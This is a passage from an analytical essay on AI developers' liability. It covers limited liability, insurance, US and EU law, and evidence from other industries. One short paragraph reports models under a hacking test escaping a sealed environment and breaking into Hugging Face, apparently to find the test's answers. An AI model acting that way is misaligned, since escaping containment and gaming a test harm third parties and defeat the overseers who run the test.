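The remedies differ, though. The developer with $100 billion would choose the safe product if it had enough insurance to cover the whole disaster, at a premium that reflected the risk. The overconfident founders already face full liability and still choose the riskier product. They would switch to the safe one only if they expected to pay more than $2.2 trillion after a disaster, which is over twice the harm.

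AI companies may be overconfident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research finding that founders of technology start-ups are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk. It adds that companies quickly correct their estimates of frequent accidents through experience, but cannot do the same for rare catastrophes. Venture capital makes it harder to tell whether a company takes risks because it underestimates them or because its investors stand to gain. A fund that backs fifty start-ups can lose no more than it invests in each, and one great success can pay for all the failures, so even a fund that judges the risks accurately may want its companies to take large ones. It will then look for founders who are willing to take those risks, some of whom are willing because they do not see the danger.

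Competition adds a selection effect called the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize, and the first developer to release a dangerous system may likewise be the one that most underestimated the danger. Suppose several developers could each pay for the whole trillion-dollar disaster. Each would build the risky product without the measure if it put the chance of disaster below 0.22%. If each independently has a 10% chance of making an estimate that low, the chance that at least one builds the product is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably correlated, which would weaken the effect.

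The problem would remain even if every developer wanted only to benefit humanity, because one developer with a mistaken estimate could still release the product. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that forces like these matter more for the leading AI developers than an inability to pay. It supports this with a thought experiment about whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. The paper's guess is that they would not. The conclusion may be true, but the thought experiment is weak evidence for it. In the trillion-dollar example, raising the developer's stake from $100 billion to $180 billion does not change its decision, even though only limited liability distorts its incentives.

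### Benefits that developers do not capture

The main objection to this argument is that developers also miss out on many of the benefits of their products, because users often gain much more than they pay and rivals copy good ideas. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that innovators usually have too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strong regulation of AI makes this worse. If they are right, developers might neglect risky products that would be worth having, and limited liability might usefully encourage them to develop such products.

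Whether it does depends on how much of the benefit developers capture. The table shows society's expected gain from each option if the developer's profit is all, half or a fifth of each product's value.

| Developer's share of the benefits | Risky product without the measure ($bn) | Risky product with the measure ($bn) | Safe product ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Half | 6 | 9 | 11.6 |
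| A fifth | 30 | 33 | 29 |

If the developer captures only half of the benefits, every option is worth more to society than before. This increases the total worth investing and may be a good reason to subsidise AI research, but it doesn't correct the choice between safe and risky products. The safe product is still the best of the three for society, and the developer with $100 billion at stake still chooses the worst.

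If the developer captures a fifth of the benefits, the risky product with the measure becomes the best option for society. This happens once the share falls below about 31%, because the extra benefits of the risky product then exceed the cost of the measure plus the $5 billion of expected harm that remains. With a share of a fifth, full liability would backfire, because a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would build the safe product, which is $4 billion worse for society than the best option. The developer with $100 billion would build the risky product, which is slightly better for society than the safe one, though it would still wrongly skip the measure.

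These figures assume that the developer captures the same share of each product's benefits. If the uncaptured benefits were instead the same dollar amount for both products, the safe product would still be the best choice, however large that amount. The objection holds only if the risky product's uncaptured benefits exceed the safe product's by more than $4.8 billion.

It is hard to say whether riskier or safer products create more benefits that their developers cannot charge for. An autonomous agent may have many such uses, including some its developer never thought of. But some researchers want to build AI systems that are safe by design or come with mathematical guarantees, which would take basic research that is expensive at the start and easy for rivals to copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore predicts that competing companies will do too little of it. *What General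 Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises work by the economist Daron Acemoglu showing that differences in markups, like external harm, can bias the direction of technology away from what is best for society, since a developer may prefer one product to another because it can charge more for it.

Langlais and Li (2024) show in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* that liability leads to the right investment in research only under demanding conditions. They model a monopolist developing robots that may injure strangers. The monopolist and its customers take the right amount of care under either strict liability or negligence, but the monopolist may invest too much or too little in research. It invests the right amount only if it charges each customer the most that customer would pay, a regulator sets output at the best level for society, and the courts apply strict liability.

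Some models that favour restraint largely exclude the possibility that developers are too cautious. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that a firm never wants less development than society does. They suggest that this could be because the firm does not bear all of the harm, or because it receives a disproportionate part of the gains. Whether a developer is too eager or too reluctant to release a single product depends on how its share of the benefits compares with its share of the harm. For example, a developer that captures a fifth of the benefits will be too eager if it pays for a tenth of the harm, and too reluctant if it pays for half.

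The same developer can therefore be too cautious about some products and too bold about others. If it has $100 billion to lose and the courts apply strict liability, it pays for all the damage from a $50 billion disaster but a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion one. If it also captures a fifth of the benefits of everything it makes, it will be too cautious about products that could do $50 billion of damage and too bold about products that could do $1 trillion.

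## How exposed AI developers are: assets, insurance and the law

The developer in the trillion-dollar example has $100 billion to lose. Real developers range from start-ups with less than $10 million of annual revenue to companies worth trillions of dollars. How much each would pay after a disaster depends on its assets, its insurance and how much of the harm a court would hold it liable for.

### Which developers could pay

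Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks which developers could survive an unexpected damages bill of $20 billion. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Cohere and Mistral probably could not, because their value lay mostly in algorithms, brand names and employees. Employees are not assets that a bankrupt company can sell to pay damages, and because California does not enforce non-compete clauses, many of them could leave for a rival as soon as the company got into trouble.

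OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. OpenAI had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024 and probably did not have $20 billion in cash. Investors had just valued it at $300 billion and might have given it more money, but they might equally have rushed to sell. Trout thought xAI was better placed, partly because it had a large supercomputer and partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. Musk's backing is a weak reason because limited liability protects his fortune, which would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

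Trout's conclusion that an inability to pay is not the main distortion reversed an earlier view. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, which did not fund the research. An insurer could use either conclusion to argue for compulsory insurance, so the job gives Trout no obvious reason to favour this one. A more serious limitation is that the test provides little evidence about disasters that cost far more than $20 billion.

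Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from cash. It had $131 billion on hand before its initial public offering and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In early 2025 it was valued at about $60 billion. The price of its offering in November 2026 implied a value of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026).

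A $200 billion bill would exceed that cash. The share sale raised $81 billion, but some of it probably went to existing shareholders, who also planned to sell, according to EconoTimes. To pay the bill, Anthropic would need to borrow or issue more shares, which it could probably do if investors still believed in the business.

If a disaster caused $1 trillion in harm, how much victims recovered and owners lost would depend mostly on what it did to the business. If Anthropic kept its full value of $1.5 trillion, it could in principle pay every victim in full and leave its owners with $500 billion. If customers left and its value fell by half, victims could collect at most $750 billion, even by taking over the entire company, and the owners would lose $1.5 trillion, more than the harm itself. Victims can therefore be undercompensated even when the owners had a strong financial reason to be careful.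 The basic judgment-proof model leaves this out because, as Trout points out, it includes only a company's current assets, not its future profits.

Victims would also compete with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim compensation for broken contracts, and American bankruptcy law generally ranks such claims equally with those of accident victims. If it had $200 billion left and owed $200 billion each to victims and suppliers, the victims would receive half of what they were owed.

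A rich parent company does not guarantee payment either. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion ahead of a planned listing in June 2026, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). But limited liability protects a parent as a shareholder, much as it protects the teacher with $5,000 of shares. If xAI alone were liable, victims could reach SpaceX's money only by showing that SpaceX had itself done wrong, or by persuading a court to disregard the separation between the two companies.

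The table gives rough answers for three sizes of bill, assuming that the named company is itself liable for the whole amount. The figures for OpenAI, the largest technology companies and the smaller start-ups are Trout's, from 2025. OpenAI is probably worth more now, but it has not yet listed its shares, and its finances are less public than Anthropic's.

| Developer | Resources | $20bn | $200bn | $1tn |
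|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each, market values in the trillions | Yes | Probably | Only if most of the market value survived |
| Anthropic | $131bn on hand before listing, market value $1.5tn | Yes | Probably, by raising money | Only if most of the market value survived |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Sought a valuation of $1.75tn | Probably | Probably, by raising money | Only if most of the market value survived |
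| OpenAI | Valued at $300bn | Probably | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Smaller start-ups | Valued at about $1bn to $13bn | No | No | No |

### How much insurance would add

Developers typically hold some insurance that might cover an AI accident. Trout describes three relevant types. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a badly built agent put a bug in a customer's code. Commercial general liability insurance might pay if a model inside a physical product injured someone. A cyber policy might occasionally pay if the developer's agent opened a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers can dispute coverage, although courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

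Insurance may not cover a catastrophe, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The worm might fall under two of these exclusions if a foreign government released it and it shut down a power grid. Policies also cap the payout for a single error, and that cap can be far below the policy's total limit.

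Since 2025, insurers have been preparing to exclude much more. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes its three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from a company's products and completed work, which is probably the cover a model developer would most want after an accident.

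The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because an opponent alleged that AI was involved (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

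It is unclear how much cover insurers have withdrawn. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers that get approval don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use them. In July 2026, a lawyer and a Verisk executive both told Insurance Journal that it was too early to know how widely insurers would adopt the exclusions.

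For the leading developers, the exclusions matter less than how little cover is available. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 1.5% of a $20 billion bill. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). The company also told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

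Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and some are not for developers. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported that Testudo, a new AI insurer, would not yet cover companies that sell generative AI, saying their errors and omissions policies already covered them.

Insurers sell far larger policies in other industries. Trout found that the biggest, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars each, and that a company with several might have as much as $20 billion of cover. But a $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of the roughly $1.1 trillion in spare capital that supports all property and casualty policies in the United States. Insurers are especially wary of AI because thousands of businesses use the same few models, so a fault in a popular model could produce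 10,000 claims in the same week. House fires carry less of this risk, since a fire in Ohio does not make one in Texas more likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company that its customer owns. A captive can bring tax advantages and access to reinsurers, but the developer still bears whatever risk the captive keeps, so that part of the coverage adds nothing to what victims can collect.

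Lack of insurance affects rich and poor developers differently. A developer with enough money to pay for the harm it causes arguably has more reason to be careful without insurance, since it cannot pass the loss to an insurer. But an uninsured start-up with $1 billion can pay only a small part of a $20 billion loss, and its victims bear the rest.

### Losses that American courts might not count

The examples so far assume that courts order the developer to pay for all the harm. In a real case it might owe much less. The criminal's worm can be compared with an accident in which nobody intended harm. Allen describes a small one from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for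 the answers to the test. Suppose that a similar agent broke into a hospital network instead and shut it down.

The United States has few statutes on liability for harm caused by AI, so the general law of accidents applies. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for claims against model developers, but wants courts to fill two gaps in negligence law.

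One gap in the duty of care is that American courts are much more reluctant to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money than when the victim has been injured or had property damaged. A hospital whose patients die has a stronger claim than a shipping firm whose undamaged vessels sit idle for a month. In the original worm case, the damage was $100 billion and the developer could pay $20 billion. If $80 billion of that damage were lost income that the courts refused to count, the developer would owe $20 billion and could pay in full. It would not be judgment-proof, but other people would still bear four-fifths of the harm.

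Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. That would probably cover an agent that emptied strangers' bank accounts, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model that only helped a criminal do so.

The other gap is the difficulty of proving that the developer was careless. In product cases, courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models whose behaviour resembles a crime or clearly falls short of what people can expect. This would help the hospital that a runaway agent attacked, which has no way of knowing what happened inside the developer's laboratory. It would help the worm's victims less, since the model may have done just what its user asked. They would still have to show that a careful developer would have installed stronger safeguards.

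Victims must then show that the carelessness caused their loss. The developer could argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model to write the worm instead, and this argument will become more plausible as freely downloadable models become more capable. After a runaway agent, the difficulty is getting the evidence. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete log of what the agents did, along with $100 million of computing power for the community's defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote in September 2026. A lawsuit could force a developer to hand over such records, but a victim cannot sue without knowing which company's agent attacked it.

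Victims face a further obstacle when the harm results from a deliberate crime, because courts often blame the criminal alone unless the defendant ought to have guarded against that sort of crime. Developers may struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen the danger. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned in a filing that its most capable models could give malicious actors useful help with dangerous weapons and that people might get round its safeguards. But victims can use such warnings only if developers look for the dangers and write them down. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage both, and therefore considers it "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern AI.

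A victim who cannot prove negligence might try product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. But Ramakrishnan lists several activities it may not cover, including releasing open-source models, storing model files that thieves might steal, and using a developer's own models internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so OpenAI had not sold the product involved to anyone.

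### Contracts that move the loss to customers

If a business was using the agent when it attacked the hospital, the hospital might sue that business instead of the developer. The business could try to recover the money from the developer, but their contract would probably limit how much it could recover. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Allen reports that other developers have similar terms. Under these terms, a customer that pays $1 million a year for an agent and owes a hospital $500 million because of it could recover at most $1 million.

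The main exception is intellectual property. Several developers promise to cover customers who are sued for infringement, and Sellers notes that Anthropic's filing disclosed some indemnities with no upper limit. These promises do not extend to deaths, injuries or cyberattacks.

The hospital never signed the contract, so its liability limit does not stop the hospital from suing the developer directly. But the hospital may choose the defendant whose mistake is easier to prove, which will often be the business that gave an agent too much access. If that business is small, the defendant is judgment-proof even though a trillion-dollar company built the agent.

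### What American courts have decided

The first major group of injury cases about general-purpose models concerns harm to users, not strangers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence and product liability. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Other families have brought similar cases, including one against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old.

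These cases weaken the argument that product liability can never apply to a chatbot. They have little bearing on the worm, because a user who dies after months of conversation had a direct relationship with the developer and suffered physical harm. The smallest well-known award was against a company that merely used a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a customer. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment shows that developers can face very large claims. But copyright holders have a well-established right to sue over purely financial losses, which the hospital's idle suppliers generally lack.

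### European law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. This left the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date.

The revised directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly covers software and AI systems. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. A manufacturer remains liable even if someone else's act contributed to the damage, and it cannot exclude its liability by contract. The directive also drops an earlier provision that let countries cap the total a manufacturer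 paid for deaths and injuries from identical products.

Nearly all of the worm's direct victims would still get nothing under the reform. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A patient injured by the attack might have a claim if the model was defective, but the hospital, the bank and the shipping firm would have to rely on other national laws, which often require proof of fault. *New product liability in the Age of AI* (De Boiscuillé, 2026) calls the reform a "conservative modernisation" that brings AI within the law's reach but has limited ability to compensate victims.

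### The expectation of a rescue

A developer might also expect the government to pay for part of the harm. Trout calls the resulting carelessness charity hazard. Suppose the developer in the trillion-dollar example could pay the full $1 trillion, but thinks the government might cover all but $100 billion. It would skip the $2 billion safety measure only once it put the chance of such a rescue above two-thirds, but it would then do so even though it could pay for all of the harm.

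An AI developer facing collapse would have reasons to expect government help. If Anthropic collapsed, suppliers counting on its $800 billion of computing commitments would be in trouble, and businesses throughout the economy would lose a tool they rely on. Governments have also agreed in advance to share the cost of nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, after private insurers would not cover them alone.

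Still, a government could compensate the hospitals and let the developer go bankrupt. The owners would then lose their whole investment, and their incentives would be unchanged. Even if the government kept the company running, it could take most of the shares, as the United States did with the insurer AIG in 2008. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a federal backstop for AI investment, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that other developers would replace any that failed. Both were talking about ordinary business failure, and neither statement would bind a government after a catastrophe. The expectation of a rescue could weaken developers' incentives, but there is little evidence that it already does.

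### Where losses are capped

Small developers lack the assets to pay for $20 billion in harm, and the same is probably true of almost any developer if a $1 trillion disaster also wrecks its business. The richest companies could pay for harm between those amounts, so their exposure depends more on how much of it a court would hold them liable for.

In the trillion-dollar example, suppose the courts apply strict liability to a developer that could pay the full $1 trillion but expects to owe only part of it because of the legal obstacles. It would buy the $2 billion safety measure only if it expected to pay for at least 40% of the harm on average, and it would choose the safe product over the risky one only if that share were above 22%. If four-fifths of the harm were lost income that the courts would not count, the share could be at most 20%. The developer would then build the risky product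 without the measure, as it would if it had only $100 billion.

Larger reserves or more insurance would not change that decision, because the developer can already pay everything it expects to owe. It might choose differently if it feared losing its customers or its licence to operate, or if its managers did not want to hurt anyone.

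## What happened in other industries when liability was limited or extended

Nobody can yet observe how AI developers respond to a limit on their losses, because no AI disaster has come close to bankrupting a developer. In older industries, legislatures and courts have sometimes changed how much companies could lose by harming strangers, and economists have compared the affected companies with similar ones whose exposure stayed the same.

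### Oil and gas producers in Texas

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, so the owner of a small company may prefer to close it and leave the well to the state. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas law that made this less attractive.

The law required every producer to post a bond, which is money the state can claim if the producer leaves pollution behind. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, reports that a company could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond, or more than a hundred with a $250,000 bond. Nearly all producers bought the bond from an insurer. A low-risk company with five wells might pay $330 a year for it, and a high-risk one $2,475. Before the law,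 most producers paid the state a flat fee of $100 a year instead of posting a bond.

Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Its renewal month depended on when it had first registered, so it could not choose how soon the rule applied to it. Boomhower compared companies due to renew just before the rule took effect in March 2002 with those due to renew just after. The share leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%.

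The table gives exit rates from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, by company size, for companies that were already producing before 1997. Each year starts in March.

| Share of companies leaving | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
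| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The judgment-proof model predicts this pattern, because the smallest companies had the most to gain from walking away from their wells, while the largest could probably pay for them anyway. However, the low exit rates in 2003 suggest that some of the companies that left in 2002 might have closed within a few years even without the rule. Rising oil prices may also have kept more companies in business after 2002.

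The small companies that stayed cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Pollution also fell. After the reform, departing companies left behind 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% per lease. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that this decline was among small drillers, not large ones.

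The rule worked partly by driving out careless companies and by making the others more careful. In the 2015 version of the study, violations per well fell by 19% overall and by 16% among companies that stayed in business. A rule requiring full insurance would have a similar effect on the developer in the trillion-dollar example. The premium for the risky product without the safety measure would exceed the profit from it, so the developer would have to buy the measure, build the safe product or leave the business.

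The evidence about pollution is weaker than the evidence about exit. Accidents are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and something else could have changed in between. Louisiana, which had no such reform, provides a check. The share of departing companies that left unplugged wells fell by 4.6 percentage points in Texas relative to Louisiana, almost exactly the same as the fall in Texas alone.

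The largest estimated effect, on blowouts, is also the least convincing. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% relative to Louisiana, although the second estimate is so imprecise that the true fall could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%. The smaller companies that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas had accounted for only about 40% of blowouts, so the total would have fallen by only about 40% even if they had stopped having blowouts altogether. Either larger companies also changed, although the bond gave them little reason to, or something else reduced blowouts. The other two results do not have this problem, because the same smaller companies had accounted for almost all of the unplugged wells and 95% of the violations.

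### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

The Texas law made companies bear more of the harm they caused. In 1998 the US Supreme Court did roughly the opposite for parent companies of polluting subsidiaries. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up. Cleanup costs an average of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. When a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent.

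Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when the government could make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's pollution. In seven of the eleven regional circuits that the study covers, a parent could have to pay because it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In the other four, the government had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. After that decision, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had itself run the polluting facility. The decision gave parents much more protection in the seven circuits and changed little in the other four.

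*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two groups of circuits from 1994 to 2003. Its main estimates compare plants that shared a parent company and plants that emitted the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes it less likely that a regional boom or a change in local attitudes caused the result.

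The plants seem to have become less careful without producing more. Akey and Appel found that the plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, while output and employment barely changed. The effects were concentrated among subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. Investors seem to have valued that protection. Around the court's oral hearing, the shares of the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% relative to those of other parents, although they did not rise again when the court announced its decision.

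The main weakness is the statistical treatment of zeros. In about 85% of cases, a plant reported no ground emissions of the chemical in question. Because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that this common method produces estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. Akey and Appel also found an increase when they looked only at plants that had already been polluting the ground before the ruling. This makes the direction of the effect more credible, but the figure of 5% to 9% is best treated as approximate.

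The ruling changed only part of what these companies could lose. The subsidiary still had to pay for clean-ups out of its own assets, and other environmental laws still applied to working plants. The study therefore measures the effect of a little more protection, not the total effect of limited liability. This may explain why the effect seems small for a theory that predicts serious neglect. The study is also the closest match to the situation of an AI developer with a rich parent company, such as xAI.

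### Moving dangerous work to companies that cannot pay

Companies may respond to greater liability by arranging for someone else to be liable. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argue in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* that this happened in the United States in the 1970s, when the law began to hold companies responsible for diseases that workers developed long after exposure to dangerous substances. A large company could avoid such claims by leaving the hazardous stage of production to a small one, which might no longer exist when the workers fell ill. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed the entry of small companies across the economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the change in liability to substantial changes in the rate at which they entered risky sectors.

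The weakness of this design is that industries differ in many ways besides danger. Technology or foreign competition might have favoured small companies in the same sectors at the same time. Boomhower makes this criticism of earlier studies generally, including one by Alberini and Austin (2002), who compared American states with different liability rules. They found fewer toxic releases in states with strict liability, except among the smallest companies. If that exception is real, moving dangerous work to small companies would undo much of the benefit of strict liability.

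*Liability and organizational choice* (2002), however, finds that oil companies contracted out less as their liability grew after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. A contractor with few assets has little reason to be careful, so hiring one makes accidents more likely, and the company that hired it may still have to pay for part of the damage. If that extra cost is greater than the liability the company avoids by contracting out, it does better to do the work itself. This evidence comes from one industry after one notorious disaster, and oil companies may also have wanted closer control of their ships to protect their reputations.

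The two findings are compatible, because contracting out should be most attractive when the hiring company can expect to escape nearly all claims. That is more likely with a disease that appears twenty years later than with a visible oil slick. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows in a theoretical model how the law can affect this choice. If a company has more bargaining power than the agent it hires, and the agent may be unable to pay, a regulator that wants to minimize accidents should fine only the company. Any part of the fine that falls on the agent weakens the incentive to be careful, because the agent may not have the money.

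The newest evidence again comes from oil and gas wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) covers hundreds of thousands of well sales between companies from 1992 to 2023. As wells aged and earned less, companies were more likely to sell them, and the least valuable wells tended to go to the weakest companies. The NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not been sold.

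The sellers may have had a motive other than escaping the cost of plugging. A small company with low overheads may be able to make money from a well that a large one would close, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to remain in production. The study had no change in the law to help separate the two motives, and a company may sell its most troublesome wells first. But whatever the seller intended, the risk to the public is higher because the new owner is less able to pay.

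AI developers could shift risk in a similar way by licensing their models to start-ups that sell autonomous agents. Whether they would want to depends on how likely courts would be to hold them liable anyway. The oil spill study suggests that a serious chance of having to pay part of the cost can be enough to discourage this kind of risk-shifting.

### Bankers and laboratory subjects

The amount that companies in these studies could lose varied, but their shareholders and managers could not lose their personal wealth. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could, because they had double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also have to pay in up to the face value of their shares. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that banks took less risk in states with this rule, although the difference was weaker during widespread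 financial distress. States that chose double liability may also have been more cautious about banking in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers within New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws on married women's property protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose if their banks failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. These bankers may have differed in other ways, but the effect was strongest where the wife's family was relatively rich, as one would expect if the protection caused it.

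These results matter for AI because they concern the people who make the decisions. The New England evidence suggests that putting executives' personal wealth at risk might make some of them more cautious. But it comes from small local banks, where one manager's family fortune could be large compared with the bank.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2014), participants decided whether to pay for safety when an accident would harm someone else. The experiment varied the liability rule and whether participants could afford full compensation. Liability increased spending on safety, but by much less than theory predicts, mainly because many people paid for safety even when they faced no liability. This is a reason to expect less of liability, but it is hard to know how far the result applies to companies,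 because the stakes in a laboratory are small and participants don't have to answer to investors or keep up with rivals.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power seems to contradict the idea that capping losses leads to carelessness. Congress capped liability for reactor accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and American reactors have since done little harm to outsiders. The original cap was $560 million, of which insurers would pay $60 million and the government the rest. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor operators have since taken over the government's share, and the cap has risen to more than $16 billion.

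The Act's origin gives some support to the theory. Manufacturers and utilities had told Congress that they would not build reactors if they faced unlimited claims. Companies seeking legal protection have a reason to exaggerate, but if these companies were telling the truth, the cap led to more reactors being built, as Shavell's model would predict.

It is much harder to learn whether the cap made operators less careful, because the government also regulated them strictly. An operator needs a licence to build and run a reactor, and federal inspectors can shut it down. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes two other pressures on operators to be careful. One is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that is the only seller of insurance against harm to outsiders. Accidents are too rare for it to set premiums from past losses, so it models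 how they might happen and sends engineers to inspect the plants.

The nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors visit plants and share what they learn across the industry. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Operators also have a financial reason to watch one another, since an accident at one plant can require all of them to contribute to the compensation.

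Trout calls this system a success and proposes a similar one for AI. The safety record is consistent with that view, but every commercial reactor in the country operates under both the cap and the regulations, so researchers cannot separate their effects by comparing American reactors.

Nuclear operators also had a strong reason to be careful apart from liability, because an accident usually destroys an expensive asset that they own. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the ruined reactor cost about $1 billion. An AI developer, by contrast, keeps its data centres and its model if the model helps a criminal to write a worm. A cap on liability could therefore matter more for AI than it did for nuclear power.

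Japan put no legal cap on nuclear operators' liability. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the plant's owner, TEPCO, could not compensate the victims without government support, and the government took control of the company. The case illustrates that a company's assets limit what it can pay even when the law does not cap its liability, though a single accident is little evidence of how careful Japanese operators were in general.

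### Why AI may be different

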